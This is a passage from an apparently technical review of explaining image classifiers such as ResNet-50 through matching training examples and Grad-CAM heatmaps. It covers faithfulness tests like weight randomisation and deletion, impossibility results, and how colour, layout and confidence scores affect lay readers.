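where $p$ and $p'$ are the two lists of probabilities, and $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the label $y$ and zeros elsewhere. For the input, $y$ is the predicted label. The second factor is the ordinary cosine similarity. The first is usually negative if the labels differ, which pushes images with other labels to the bottom of the ranking. The measure therefore finds matching labels largely because it uses them.

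### How many images, and from which classes

Displays usually contain three to five examples. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed three. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen showed at most five, because earlier research had found explanations containing ten or more images hard to interpret.

Whether the search covers the whole training set or only the predicted class matters more. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen searched only the predicted class, so every image they retrieved had the predicted label. If the network labels an elegant tern "Caspian tern", the display shows three Caspian terns, as it would for any photograph given that label. The matching labels are therefore no evidence that the prediction is right. The only evidence is how much the pictures look alike, and the reader has no photograph of an elegant tern for comparison.

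When the search covers the whole training set, the neighbours' labels can disagree, so they carry information. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used these labels to build a classifier that finds the 20 nearest neighbours by cosine distance between ResNet-50 feature vectors and returns their most common label. Its confidence is the share of neighbours with that label. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 74.77%, compared with 76.13% for ResNet-50. However, users saw only neighbours with the most common label, so they could detect disagreement only from the confidence score or when fewer than five images appeared.

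Neighbours from the whole training set are still not independent evidence for a prediction, because the search uses the same features. If a blue sky causes the last layer to choose the wrong class, it can also cause the search to return the wrong images. A single close match is especially weak evidence. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet-50 that identified 85.83% of bird photographs correctly and re-ranked its most probable species by the similarity between the input and each species' nearest training photograph. The top-ranked species was then correct only 60.20% of the time.

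They proposed showing the nearest photograph from each of the five most probable classes, so that the reader can check whether another species fits better. In their user study, people caught more of the classifier's mistakes with this display than with five examples of the predicted species, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

### Weighting features by their contribution

Plain distance treats all 2,048 features alike, although some may have almost no weight in the predicted class's score. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) proposes comparing each feature's contribution to that score instead of its value. The paper describes a twin system, in which the network makes the prediction and a nearest-neighbour search over the same training data, guided by the network's weights, supplies the explanation.

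In ResNet-50, the contribution of feature $k$ to class $c$ is $w_{c,k} f_k$. The contributions add up to the logit minus its constant, as do the values of Grad-CAM's signed map. Grad-CAM divides this total among 49 places, while contribution weighting divides it among 2,048 features. For two photographs with the same predicted class, the weighted distance is

$$d_c(f,g) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_{c,k}^2\,(f_k-g_k)^2}.$$

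A network with two features shows the difference. Suppose the first feature responds to a boxer's muzzle and the second to cushions, and the class "boxer" has weights (2, 0). The input has features (3, 1), and the network labels the input and two candidates "boxer".

| Photograph | Features | Contributions to "boxer" | Plain distance to input | Weighted distance to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (6, 0) | – | – |
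| Candidate *a* | (3, 4) | (6, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Candidate *b* | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |

With either plain Euclidean or cosine distance, the match is *b*, which has the same cushion response as the input but a much weaker muzzle response. With weighted distance, the match is *a*, which has the same muzzle response as the input. A person may well find *a* less similar, since it is full of cushions, and would need to know that cushions do not count for "boxer" to understand why it was chosen.

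Like a heatmap for a single class, the weighted match ignores the scores of other classes. Suppose the only other class is "sofa", with weights (0, 1). The weighted distance between the input and *a* is zero, but the network gives "boxer" a probability of 99% for the input and only 88% for *a*, because the cushions in *a* raise the "sofa" score.

Part of the weighting is also arbitrary, for the same reason as in Grad-CAM. Adding 2 to both classes' weights for cushions changes no probability, but the weights for "boxer" become (2, 2). The contributions are then (6, 2) for the input, (6, 8) for *a* and (2, 2) for *b*. The weighted distances are 6 and 4, so the match is *b* again. Weighting by the difference between the two classes, (2, −1), avoids the problem and gives *a* in both cases.

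Kenny and Keane measured how often the nearest neighbour's label agreed with the network's prediction. Over five tests on collections of small images, agreement averaged 84.9% without weighting and 99.6% with it. In the hardest test, which used features from InceptionResNetV2, a 572-layer convolutional network, weighting raised agreement from 70.5% to 98.4%. They first removed the training images that the network misclassified, but the methods ranked much the same when those images were included.

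According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), the weighting tends to find neighbours that have the same predicted class as the input and for which similar features are important. The match in predicted class is partly built in, because the method weights each image for the class the network predicts for it. Images with different predicted classes are therefore multiplied by different weights, which tends to separate them. High agreement between predicted classes shows that the search imitates the network well, but it does not show that the network is right.

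deel-ai's *COLE*, an implementation named after Kenny and Keane's method, can run this search, but its settings need checking. According to its documentation, it uses Euclidean distance and returns one example by default. If the programmer does not name a layer, it computes contributions for the photograph's pixels instead of the network's features.

### Matching parts of photographs

When the search compares whole photographs, the background can determine the match. The nearest-neighbour classifier in the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues labelled a photograph of an ibex "parachute" because its cloudy blue sky resembled the sky in parachute photographs. The researchers built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare patches instead. Both find the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance, then re-rank them. They treat each of the 49 cells in a candidate's last feature maps as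 a patch, described by 2,048 numbers.

EMD-Corr compares every patch of the input with every patch of the candidate, 2,401 pairs in all. It then computes an earth mover's distance, which treats the input's patches as piles of earth and finds the way to move them onto the candidate's patches with the least work. Moving earth between dissimilar patches takes more work. The five pairs with the most earth moved between them determine the candidate's score.

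CHM-Corr works in the reverse order. A separate network first matches each patch of the input to a patch of the candidate. CHM-Corr then keeps only the input patches whose cosine similarity to the feature vector of the whole candidate is at least 0.55, and adds up the similarities of the five best pairs.

In both cases, the label is the most common one among the 20 highest-ranked candidates. The display shows up to five candidates with that label and outlines the five matched patches in each. In preliminary trials, three pairs gave users too little information, and nine or more made the picture too crowded.

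| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet with a "toaster" patch | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 55.04% | 85.83% |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.77% | 59.30% | 85.46% |
| EMD-Corr | 74.93% | 59.43% | 84.98% |
| CHM-Corr | 74.40% | 59.86% | 83.27% |

The second column shows results for photographs with a pasted-in pattern designed to make ResNet-50 classify them as "toaster". Comparing patches improved accuracy a little on these photographs but reduced it somewhat elsewhere. In user tests, the outlined patches helped people judge bird labels but made no clear difference for ImageNet.

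The outlined patches faithfully explain the predictions of EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr because they determine the ranking. They do not explain the predictions of an ordinary ResNet-50, which these classifiers replace and sometimes contradict. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) keeps the original network. Its method finds the most important cell of the input with a heatmap method such as class activation mapping. It then searches the input's 50 nearest neighbours for the cell with the closest features, considering only cells that were also important in their own photograph. Repeating this for other cells gives several pairs of parts. For a leopard that the network had labelled "cheetah", the pairs linked its spots and body to similar parts of cheetahs. A second version, which uses irregular regions instead of cells, linked a photograph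 of a zebra labelled "fence" to the blue backgrounds and grassy fields in photographs of fences.

The search finds a similar part in a similar photograph. Kenny and colleagues describe the matched part as the place where the network learned the feature, but the search does not show this, because the network might have learned the same feature without that photograph.

### Examples that represent a class

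The closest image of a class may be atypical, especially when the prediction is wrong. If a network misreads a badly written 6 as a 0, the nearest 0 may also be badly written and look like a 6, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, select typical examples instead. They tested the method on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their participants could not read.

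For each digit, the method applies LIME to 1,000 training images and collects the regions that often matter to the prediction. It then hides each region in turn to estimate its importance over the whole class. After grouping similar regions and removing those that largely overlap, it keeps up to seven masks, $M_1$ to $M_7$. It also makes a prototype $P_c$, an image in which each pixel is the median of that pixel over all training images of the class. Every training image $N$ of the predicted class receives the score

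$$L(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{7}\lVert M_i \odot (N-P_c)\rVert^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel, so that only differences inside the masks count. The three images with the lowest scores become the examples.

This formula does not include the input, so if the method ranks all the training images of the class, every input with the same predicted label gets the same three examples. The input can affect the selection only if an earlier nearest-neighbour search narrows down the candidates. These examples illustrate what the label means more than they explain why the network chose it for this image.

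Ford and Keane compared their method's examples with those of a twin system on 100 test images, half of them misclassified. On average, their method's examples were farther from the input (6.87 versus 4.92) but closer to the prototype (4.14 versus 5.55). This confirms that the method works as designed, since it selects for closeness to the prototype. The distances don't show whether the examples help users, but in Ford and Keane's user studies, people recognised more of the classifier's mistakes. The prototype is a median image, so it also depends on the images being aligned. A median of centred digits still looks like a digit, but a median of 1,300 photographs of boxers in different poses would be a blur.

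### Examples chosen to teach

Bayesian Teaching selects examples by their expected effect on the person who sees them. It uses a computer model of a learner in place of the person and looks for examples that lead the model to the classifier's answer. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) applied it to a ResNet-50 whose last layer they had replaced with a probabilistic one. The replacement lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 52.86%, well below that of the standard version.

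Their learner sees the input $d$ and two examples from each of two classes, the predicted class and an alternative. The probability that it gives the classifier's answer is

$$\frac{f(d \mid \tau_1)}{f(d \mid \tau_1) + f(d \mid \tau_2)},$$

where $\tau_1$ is the pair of examples from the predicted class and $\tau_2$ the pair from the alternative. The function $f(d\mid\tau)$ measures how likely the input's features are in a class known only from the pair $\tau$. It is largest when the input lies near the average of the two examples, with an adjustment for how much photographs vary within and between classes. In one trial, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". If the photograph's features are four times as likely given the two flagpole examples as given the two barn examples, the learner answers "flagpole" with a probability of 80%.

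Each trial allows about $10^{11}$ sets of four examples, too many to check, so the researchers drew 1,000 random pairs from each class, which gives a million combinations. They counted a set as helpful if the learner's probability exceeded 80%. Helpful examples improved people's predictions of the classifier's answers mainly when the classifier was right.

A nearest-neighbour search would choose the barns most similar to the input. Bayesian Teaching may instead favour barns that look unlike it, because they make "flagpole" more plausible to the learner. This helps users predict the classifier's answer but not decide whether to accept it, since the examples are chosen to make the answer plausible even when it is wrong. When the classifier was wrong, Yang and colleagues used the true class as the alternative. Outside an experiment nobody knows the true class, so a designer would have to use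 something else, such as the second most probable class.

### Similarity and influence

Influence functions and representer points also select training images, but by how much each image shaped the output. An influence function estimates how the model's error on the input would change if one training image had counted slightly more during training. Representer points split a logit into a sum with one term per training image. Each term is the image's similarity to the input multiplied by a weight that depends on the model's error on that image at the end of training. The split is exact only for a last layer trained with a certain penalty on large weights. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) describe a related approach, example attribution, which weights the training examples so that the weighted sum of their labels reproduces the prediction. A near-perfect match may have had little influence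 if the network already classified it easily, and a mislabelled image that looks quite different may have had a lot. In the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, the training item with the highest influence score had the predicted label only 37% of the time. This is a fault only if the method is meant to find similar images. The two kinds of selection can look the same on screen. Chiaburu and colleagues showed one group of users three bees chosen by gradient similarity and another group three chosen by representer points, in the same layout.

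## Checking an explanation against the classifier

Researchers don't know in advance which pixels led ResNet-50 to classify a photograph as "boxer", so they have no correct heatmap to compare with Grad-CAM's. Instead, they test faithfulness indirectly by changing the network or the photograph and checking whether the explanation changes too, or whether it correctly predicted the effect. Each test rests on an assumption, and an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

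### Randomising the network

An explanation of a trained network should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the first layer. After each stage they compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In the second, they trained smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their heatmaps should look different from those of a properly trained network.

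Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (the sharpened variant) failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. A crisp outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the label "junco" even if an edge detector produced it.

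Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how one measures similarity. Its maps changed as measured by rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by importance, but structural similarity, which compares local patterns, showed them staying close to the originals. The same was true of the maps from the two methods that failed. A theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues may explain why Grad-CAM's maps stayed close. They proved that, in a simple network with one convolutional layer and random weights, Grad-CAM's expected value at each location has a lower bound that grows with the brightness of the patch there. An untrained network can therefore produce a heatmap that follows the bright parts of the picture.

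Later work disputed the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggested that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map might then change because of this noise, even if the method is poor at showing what the network learned.

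Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because even a method that returned random noise would pass. Grad-CAM heatmaps for ResNet-50 are almost certain to change, since Grad-CAM multiplies the feature maps by the weights of the last layer, which the test replaces first. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that methods that do well on other measures can fail this test, so it is still worth running early.

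### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes regions of a photograph in order of importance, the reddest first, and records the probability of the class after each removal. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should drop quickly. The score is the area under the probability curve, and a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores regions in the same order, so a larger area is better.

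The 2 by 2 network from the section on Grad-CAM shows what the test measures. The signed map for "dog" was [2, 0; −0.5, −0.5] and the logit was 1. Setting the features in the top-left cell to zero lowers the logit to −1. Zeroing either lower cell instead raises it to 1.5, and zeroing only the top-right cell leaves it at 1. Each change is the negative of the cell's value in the signed map, so the map predicts the effect of each removal exactly.

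The finished heatmap, [1, 0; 0, 0], does not. It gives three cells the same value, although removing them has different effects. A deletion test has to put these three in some order, and the score depends on which:

| Order of removal | Start | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right | 27% | 12% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 0.22 |
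| Top left, bottom left, bottom right, top right | 27% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 50% | 0.32 |

The percentages are the probability of "dog". The same heatmap scores 0.22 or 0.32 depending on how the software breaks ties. The probability rises to 50% once the whole image has been removed, because this network has only two classes and gives them equal logits for an empty image.

With real photographs, researchers usually delete pixels instead of features. This is a harder test because it includes the convolutional layers that the signed map's sum does not cover. The deleted pixels have to be replaced with something, and the replacement can affect the result. If it is a black square, the score may fall because of the square itself and not because of what it hides, since the network may never have seen one in training. Blurring avoids the hard edges but leaves the colours, from which a network might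 still recognise sky or grass.

The choice of filling can decide the result. Jia and colleagues ran deletion tests on their wafer images with four networks, filling the holes with zeros. Grad-CAM's area was between 0.432 and 0.525 on three of them, including a variant of ResNet-18. The fourth, a small vision transformer explained through its attention weights, had an area of 0.211. With blurred pixels instead of zeros, the order of the networks reversed. The researchers concluded that a faithfulness score describes the combination of network, explanation method and filling, not the method alone. Another method, RISE, did best with zeros, at about 0.1 on all four networks. The test closely resembles RISE's own procedure, which hides random parts of the image many times and gives more weight to the masks that leave a high score.

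Scores can also be unstable from one photograph to the next. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that researchers calculated such scores in inconsistent ways, and that the scores could be too unreliable to rank heatmap methods. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, adapted one of their checks from psychological testing. It treats each photograph as a judge who ranks the methods, and measures the judges' agreement by

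$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If all photographs rank the methods identically, $\alpha$ is 1. If it is near 0, the method with the best average may well not be the best for the next photograph.

In a series of experiments, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025, *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*) found that existing evaluations do not compare heatmap methods fairly or meaningfully, because each makes its own implicit assumptions. They also found that heatmaps give too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationship between its classes, or the effect of modifying an image.

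### Overlap with the labelled object

Localisation tests compare the heatmap with a box or outline that someone has drawn around the object. The simplest version, the pointing game, counts a hit if the hottest point lies inside. Other versions measure how much of the heat lies inside. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that such tests commonly assume an accurate network must be using the intended features, which high accuracy does not guarantee.

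A heatmap can cover the object neatly and still be unfaithful. ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so a red disc painted at the centre of every picture would score well on an overlap test without any network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues blocked the bottom rows of their network's feature maps, and its accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 66.5%, which they attributed to this centring. If an overlap test had counted the animals in the unused strip as part of the object, it would have given Grad-CAM a higher score for colouring them. Grad-CAM was not the worst of the eight methods they compared; EigenCAM, a related method that does not use gradients, had more than half of its heatmap's strength in the strip.

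A heatmap can also look wrong because it faithfully shows a fault in the network. About 20% of the horse photographs in the training set of PASCAL VOC, an older image collection, carried a watermark, according to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025). If a network has learned to recognise horses by the watermark, a faithful heatmap should highlight a corner of the picture, miss the horse and fail the overlap test. Heatmaps do not necessarily reveal such a shortcut in every photograph, even when the network uses it consistently, so a few sensible-looking heatmaps are not enough to rule it out.

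Mosaics can test a heatmap without object outlines. Fresz and colleagues arrange four training photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. The score is the share of positive heat that falls on the two matching photographs, so a heatmap spread evenly over the mosaic scores 50%. Heat on the background of a matching photograph also counts toward the score.

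This test assumes that evidence for a class appears only in photographs of that class. This is reasonable for a mosaic of tabby cats and sports cars, but less so for one of Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look much alike. A faithful Grad-CAM heatmap for one breed would probably highlight the other too, because their shared features raise both logits. Gairola and colleagues also found that final layers with identical predictions can score very differently because of the arbitrary part of the logits, so a low score does not always mean that a method has misrepresented the network.

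### What theory rules out

Some limits are mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered a person who sees the value that an explanation gives to one feature, such as a pixel, and wants to infer how the output would respond if that feature changed. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The explanation is complete, meaning that its values add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline, such as a black image.
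- It is linear. If the model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get on its own.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions with any behaviour near the input.

Suppose the person has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers when one or the other is true. The theorem states that for any decision rule based only on the explanation,

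$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality, with 50% for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Two models with one feature $x$ can get the same explanation but respond differently to a small change in $x$. Suppose the input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is $x = 0$. One model outputs $x$. The other outputs $4x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $3 - 2x$ after that. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete explanation gives the feature the value 1 in both cases. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

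Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Whether Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 meets the conditions depends on what counts as a feature:

| Condition | Pixels as features | Cells of the last feature maps as features |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | Yes for the signed map, no for the finished heatmap |
| Linear | Not in general | Yes for the signed map |
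| Baseline | Grad-CAM uses none | All features set to zero |
| Rich class of models | Yes | No, the logit is a linear function of the cells |

The theorem therefore does not apply to ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM in either column. For the cells, the signed map gives the right answer, as it did in the deletion example, because the network's last step is so simple. For pixels, Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem only because it lacks the required properties, which is no reason to trust it more than Integrated Gradients.

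Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on each of three collections of small images. They then tried to infer how the output depended on single pixels, using five explanation methods that included LIME and plain gradients but not Grad-CAM. All five did about as well as guessing. Single pixels are a severe test, and people don't read a Grad-CAM heatmap one pixel at a time. The researchers propose changing the feature and running the network again, which also applies to larger regions. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. Checking whether the label stays the same when one particular patch covers the watermark takes a single run.

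*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features tend to occur together and equally good models use them differently, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Its detailed results are for decision trees and linear models, but something similar could happen with images. A dog's head and body usually appear together, and two equally accurate ResNet-50s might rely on different parts. A heatmap that is faithful to one network would then be wrong for the other, so the checks have to be repeated whenever someone retrains the network.

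### Checks on matching examples

The randomisation test can also be applied to matching examples by comparing rankings of training images instead of heatmaps. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training items by similarity to each of 500 test items, once with the trained model and once with a random one. The correlation between the two rankings should be close to zero. For a search that compares raw pixels, it is always 1 because the search does not use the network.

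The researchers did not test ResNet-50. The closest model they tested was MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, which they trained on small photographs from ten classes. Using cosine distance in the last hidden layer, the correlation was 0.07 for MobileNetV2, 0.24 for a smaller network trained on digits, and 0.60 for a simple network trained on a table of image measurements. The researchers still gave the last hidden layer a pass overall. They gave a fail to the search that used all hidden layers together, which had a correlation of 0.78 on the digits.

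In ResNet-50, randomising only the final linear layer does not change the results of a plain nearest-neighbour search, because the network computes the feature vector before that layer. A test of this search must therefore randomise the convolutional layers too. For a search that weights features by their contributions, such as Kenny and Keane's, randomising the final layer alone should change the results.

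Another check is whether the neighbours' labels match the network's prediction. Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test does this with only the nearest neighbour. For MobileNetV2, the nearest photograph had the predicted label almost 100% of the time when the search used the last hidden layer, and 30% when it used raw pixels. For a smaller network on the same photographs, the last hidden layer reached 78%. The search has to cover all classes, because a search restricted to the predicted class always passes.

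A classifier can also match the network's accuracy without agreeing with it on every photograph. The nearest-neighbour classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built on ResNet-50's features was almost as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-50. With those accuracies, the two could still disagree on nearly half of the photographs if they were wrong on different ones.

Hanawa and colleagues treat matching labels as a test of plausibility, not faithfulness. They worry that people who see a dog offered as the reason for the label "cat" will dismiss a prediction that may be correct. However, a neighbour from another class can accurately show that the network represents the photograph as a borderline case. Low agreement over many photographs is a reason to distrust the search, but hiding every mismatch would remove useful warnings. The same caution applies to their identical subclass test, which uses broad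 labels, because a faithful search will not separate cats from frogs if the network does not.

A method can pass the randomisation test and still choose irrelevant examples. Influence functions passed it, but they often selected the same few training images for many different inputs, regardless of class. These images had unusually large gradients, which gave them high scores for almost every input. Counting how often each training image appears across a few hundred displays would reveal this.

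### A procedure before release

The checks below need a few hundred photographs that were not used in training. Most of the checks have no agreed pass mark, so it helps to compare the explanation with an alternative that does not use the network. The checks only establish whether an explanation reflects the network, so separate tests with people are needed to find out whether they understand it.

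1. **Check the arithmetic.** For ResNet-50, the signed map should add up to the logit minus its constant. A search for a photograph that is already in the training set should return that photograph at a distance of zero. If either fails, the software has a bug and nothing should be shown.
2. **Randomise the weights in all layers.** Stop if most heatmaps, or most of the neighbours, stay the same.
3. **For matching examples, compare the neighbours' labels with the network's.** Search all classes. Stop if the agreement is no better than for a search on raw pixels, or if a handful of training images keeps reappearing.
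4. **For heatmaps, run deletion and insertion tests on pixels.** Use both a plain and a blurred filling. Stop if the heatmap does not beat a random order and a disc at the centre of the picture with both fillings.
5. **Look at the overlap with the object last, and do not reject a heatmap for missing it.** Cover the highlighted area and run the network again. If the score barely changes with either filling, withhold the heatmap. If it drops sharply with both, the network probably relies on something other than the object, and its developers should investigate before anyone uses its predictions.

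## Showing explanations to lay people

A Grad-CAM heatmap for ResNet-50 starts as 49 numbers, and a set of matching examples starts as a list of files and distances. Someone has to turn these into a display, choosing the colours, layout and wording. Those choices affect what people notice and how much they believe, even though they don't change the network.

### Colour, transparency and legend

Many heatmaps use a rainbow scale called jet, which runs from dark blue through green and yellow to dark red. Its brightest colours are in the middle, so brightness is a poor guide to the values. People who read coloured maps tend to assume that darker means more. Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020), in *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*, gave people maps with a legend and timed how quickly they could tell which half had the larger values.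 People answered faster when the legend matched this expectation by assigning dark colours to large values, even if the map had an obvious hotspot, as most Grad-CAM heatmaps do.

People also tend to assume that more opaque means more. Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss (2026), in *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias*, showed 95 people maps without a legend, in colours of equal lightness. They picked the side that looked more solid against the background more often than chance would predict. The backgrounds were a single colour, so the result may not fully carry over to photographs, but it suggests letting the opacity of a heatmap follow its values. If a pixel has colour $P$ in the photograph and $H$ in the overlay, the screen shows

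$$D = tH + (1-t)P,$$

where $t$ is the opacity. A constant $t$ of 0.5 roughly halves the contrast of the whole photograph, including the parts that did not matter. If $t$ rises from 0 to 0.5 with the heatmap's value, those parts keep their original look.

A Grad-CAM heatmap puts the heaviest colour over the region that matters most to the classifier. Dermatologists who advised on the design of *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) complained that rainbow heatmaps hid the lesion and made them keep switching to the original image. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) replaced the colours in its slider-controlled mock-ups with a plain mask for a similar reason. Designers can also blur the unimportant regions, which did about as well as colouring in the study by Yang and colleagues. The simplest remedy is to show the original photograph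 beside the overlay.

It is better to show a heatmap on top of the photograph than without it. In *Designing for Confidence*, Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022) showed 206 online participants explanations of Xception, another convolutional network, either on top of the photograph or on a black background. Participants rated their confidence that the system would identify the next picture correctly at an average of 5.01 out of 7 with the photograph and 4.55 without it. With the photograph, confidence did not differ significantly between clouds of points, Grad-CAM heatmaps and outlines. The study measured confidence in the system, so it does not show that participants understood the overlays better.

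The colour legend on a "boxer" heatmap could read "raised the boxer score most" at one end and "raised it least" at the other. Numbers from 0 to 1 would add little, because rescaling gives every heatmap the same range. Participants in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024) asked for scales, and some had trouble with the colours because of colour blindness.

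Changing a heatmap's colour scale may not help lay people judge whether a prediction is correct. In *See What I Mean?*, 455 online workers each judged 16 predictions using heatmaps in three colour scales. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The workers were right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance, although their average confidence was 73%. Colour had no significant effect on accuracy. The 78 workers with impaired vision, mostly colour blindness, were less confident than the others with every scale. The gap was larger with Cividis, a scale designed for colour-blind readers (effect size 0.46), than with an ordinary blue-white-red scale (0.30).

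### Heatmaps, contours and masks

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how the way an explanation is displayed affects whether people think it fits the object in the photograph. They applied Grad-CAM to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and chose imperfect results. A third of the highlighted areas were too large, a third were too small, and a third only partly overlapped the object.

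Ninety people, 41 of them college students, completed 60 trials each. One group saw heatmaps, another saw five contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a third saw masks that showed only the regions above a cut-off. In each trial, participants saw the object outlined in the photograph and nine versions of one explanation with different cut-offs. They selected every version that captured the object well, or none.

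| | Heatmap | Contours | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Extra versions accepted per 0.1 increase in overlap | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Versions accepted when the area was too large | 3.90 | 4.24 | 2.63 |

Overlap is the area shared by the explanation and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. When overlap was poor, the type of display hardly mattered. As overlap improved, people accepted heatmaps and contours more readily than masks, probably because they could discount the weaker colours. For one photograph of a polar bear, the explanation had two bright areas with a darker gap at the bear's waist. A participant shown heatmaps accepted six of the nine versions, while one shown masks accepted three. Heatmaps and contours did not differ significantly, but people found contours more tiring.

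People also accepted more versions in which the area was too large (3.59 on average) than versions in which it was too small (2.41). Of the heatmap settings, the lower cut-off, below which all values get the same colour, influenced their answers most. A designer who adjusts this cut-off for each photograph can therefore make an explanation appear to fit the object better without changing the network. Choosing one cut-off in advance and keeping it is safer. Zhao and colleagues asked only about fit with the object, but a faithful heatmap may fit badly if the network relied on the background.

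### One class or several

A reader who sees only the heatmap for "boxer" cannot tell whether the heatmap for "bulldog" would have looked the same. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in the supplementary material for *HIVE*, describe user studies that showed four Grad-CAM heatmaps side by side, each for a different class. The researchers rescaled all four with the same minimum and maximum, so a stronger red meant a larger contribution.

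A common scale still leaves out the evidence against each class. For the 2 by 2 network in the Grad-CAM section, the heatmaps on a common scale are [1, 0; 0, 0] for "dog" and [0.5, 0; 0.25, 0.25] for "cat". The dog heatmap now has the reddest cell, although the network classified the image as "cat". A display with several heatmaps should therefore print each class's score, or show one map of the difference between two classes.

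### Laying out matching examples

A phone screen has room for few more than the usual three to five examples. If the search for matches covered all classes, the examples' labels are worth showing, because a label that differs from the predicted class is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. If the search covered only the predicted class, repeating "boxer" under every photograph looks like independent evidence for the prediction. A single caption can instead state that the search included only boxers. A plain warning also helps when even the closest match is unusually distant, since few users could interpret a cosine distance of 0.4.

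Boxes around matching parts make it easier to see how two images are alike, but drawing them is also a stronger claim than showing the images alone. A designer should draw them only where a method has computed the match, rather than guess which parts belong together.

Example photographs can also accompany a heatmap. In the *HIVE* studies, people judged whether a prediction was correct from a Grad-CAM heatmap, with or without three photographs of the predicted class. The photographs raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, averaged over bird species and ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points for correct predictions and 1.4 points for incorrect ones.

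Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) warn in *How Can I Explain This to You?* that example-based explanations can expose personal information, because training photographs may show identifiable people or private places. Heatmaps mostly avoid this problem.

### The confidence score

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 Merlin users. Before seeing any explanation, eight of them asked to see how confident the app was. One of the eight could not judge how correct an answer was without a percentage.

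A reader will probably take "90%" to mean that nine out of ten such answers are right, but the softmax does not guarantee this. A designer can check by collecting test photographs for which the classifier's answer has a probability near 90% and counting how many answers are correct. If only 80% are correct, the display should show 80%.

Another Merlin user suggested that the app give a more general answer when it was unsure, such as "in the Wren family". This is easy to compute by adding the probabilities of the separate classes in the group. If "boxer" has 45%, "bull mastiff" 30% and "French bulldog" 15%, the display can read "a dog, probably a boxer", with at least 90% for "dog". These totals need the same check against test photographs.

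### Introducing a heatmap

A short introduction for a ResNet-50 heatmap could read:

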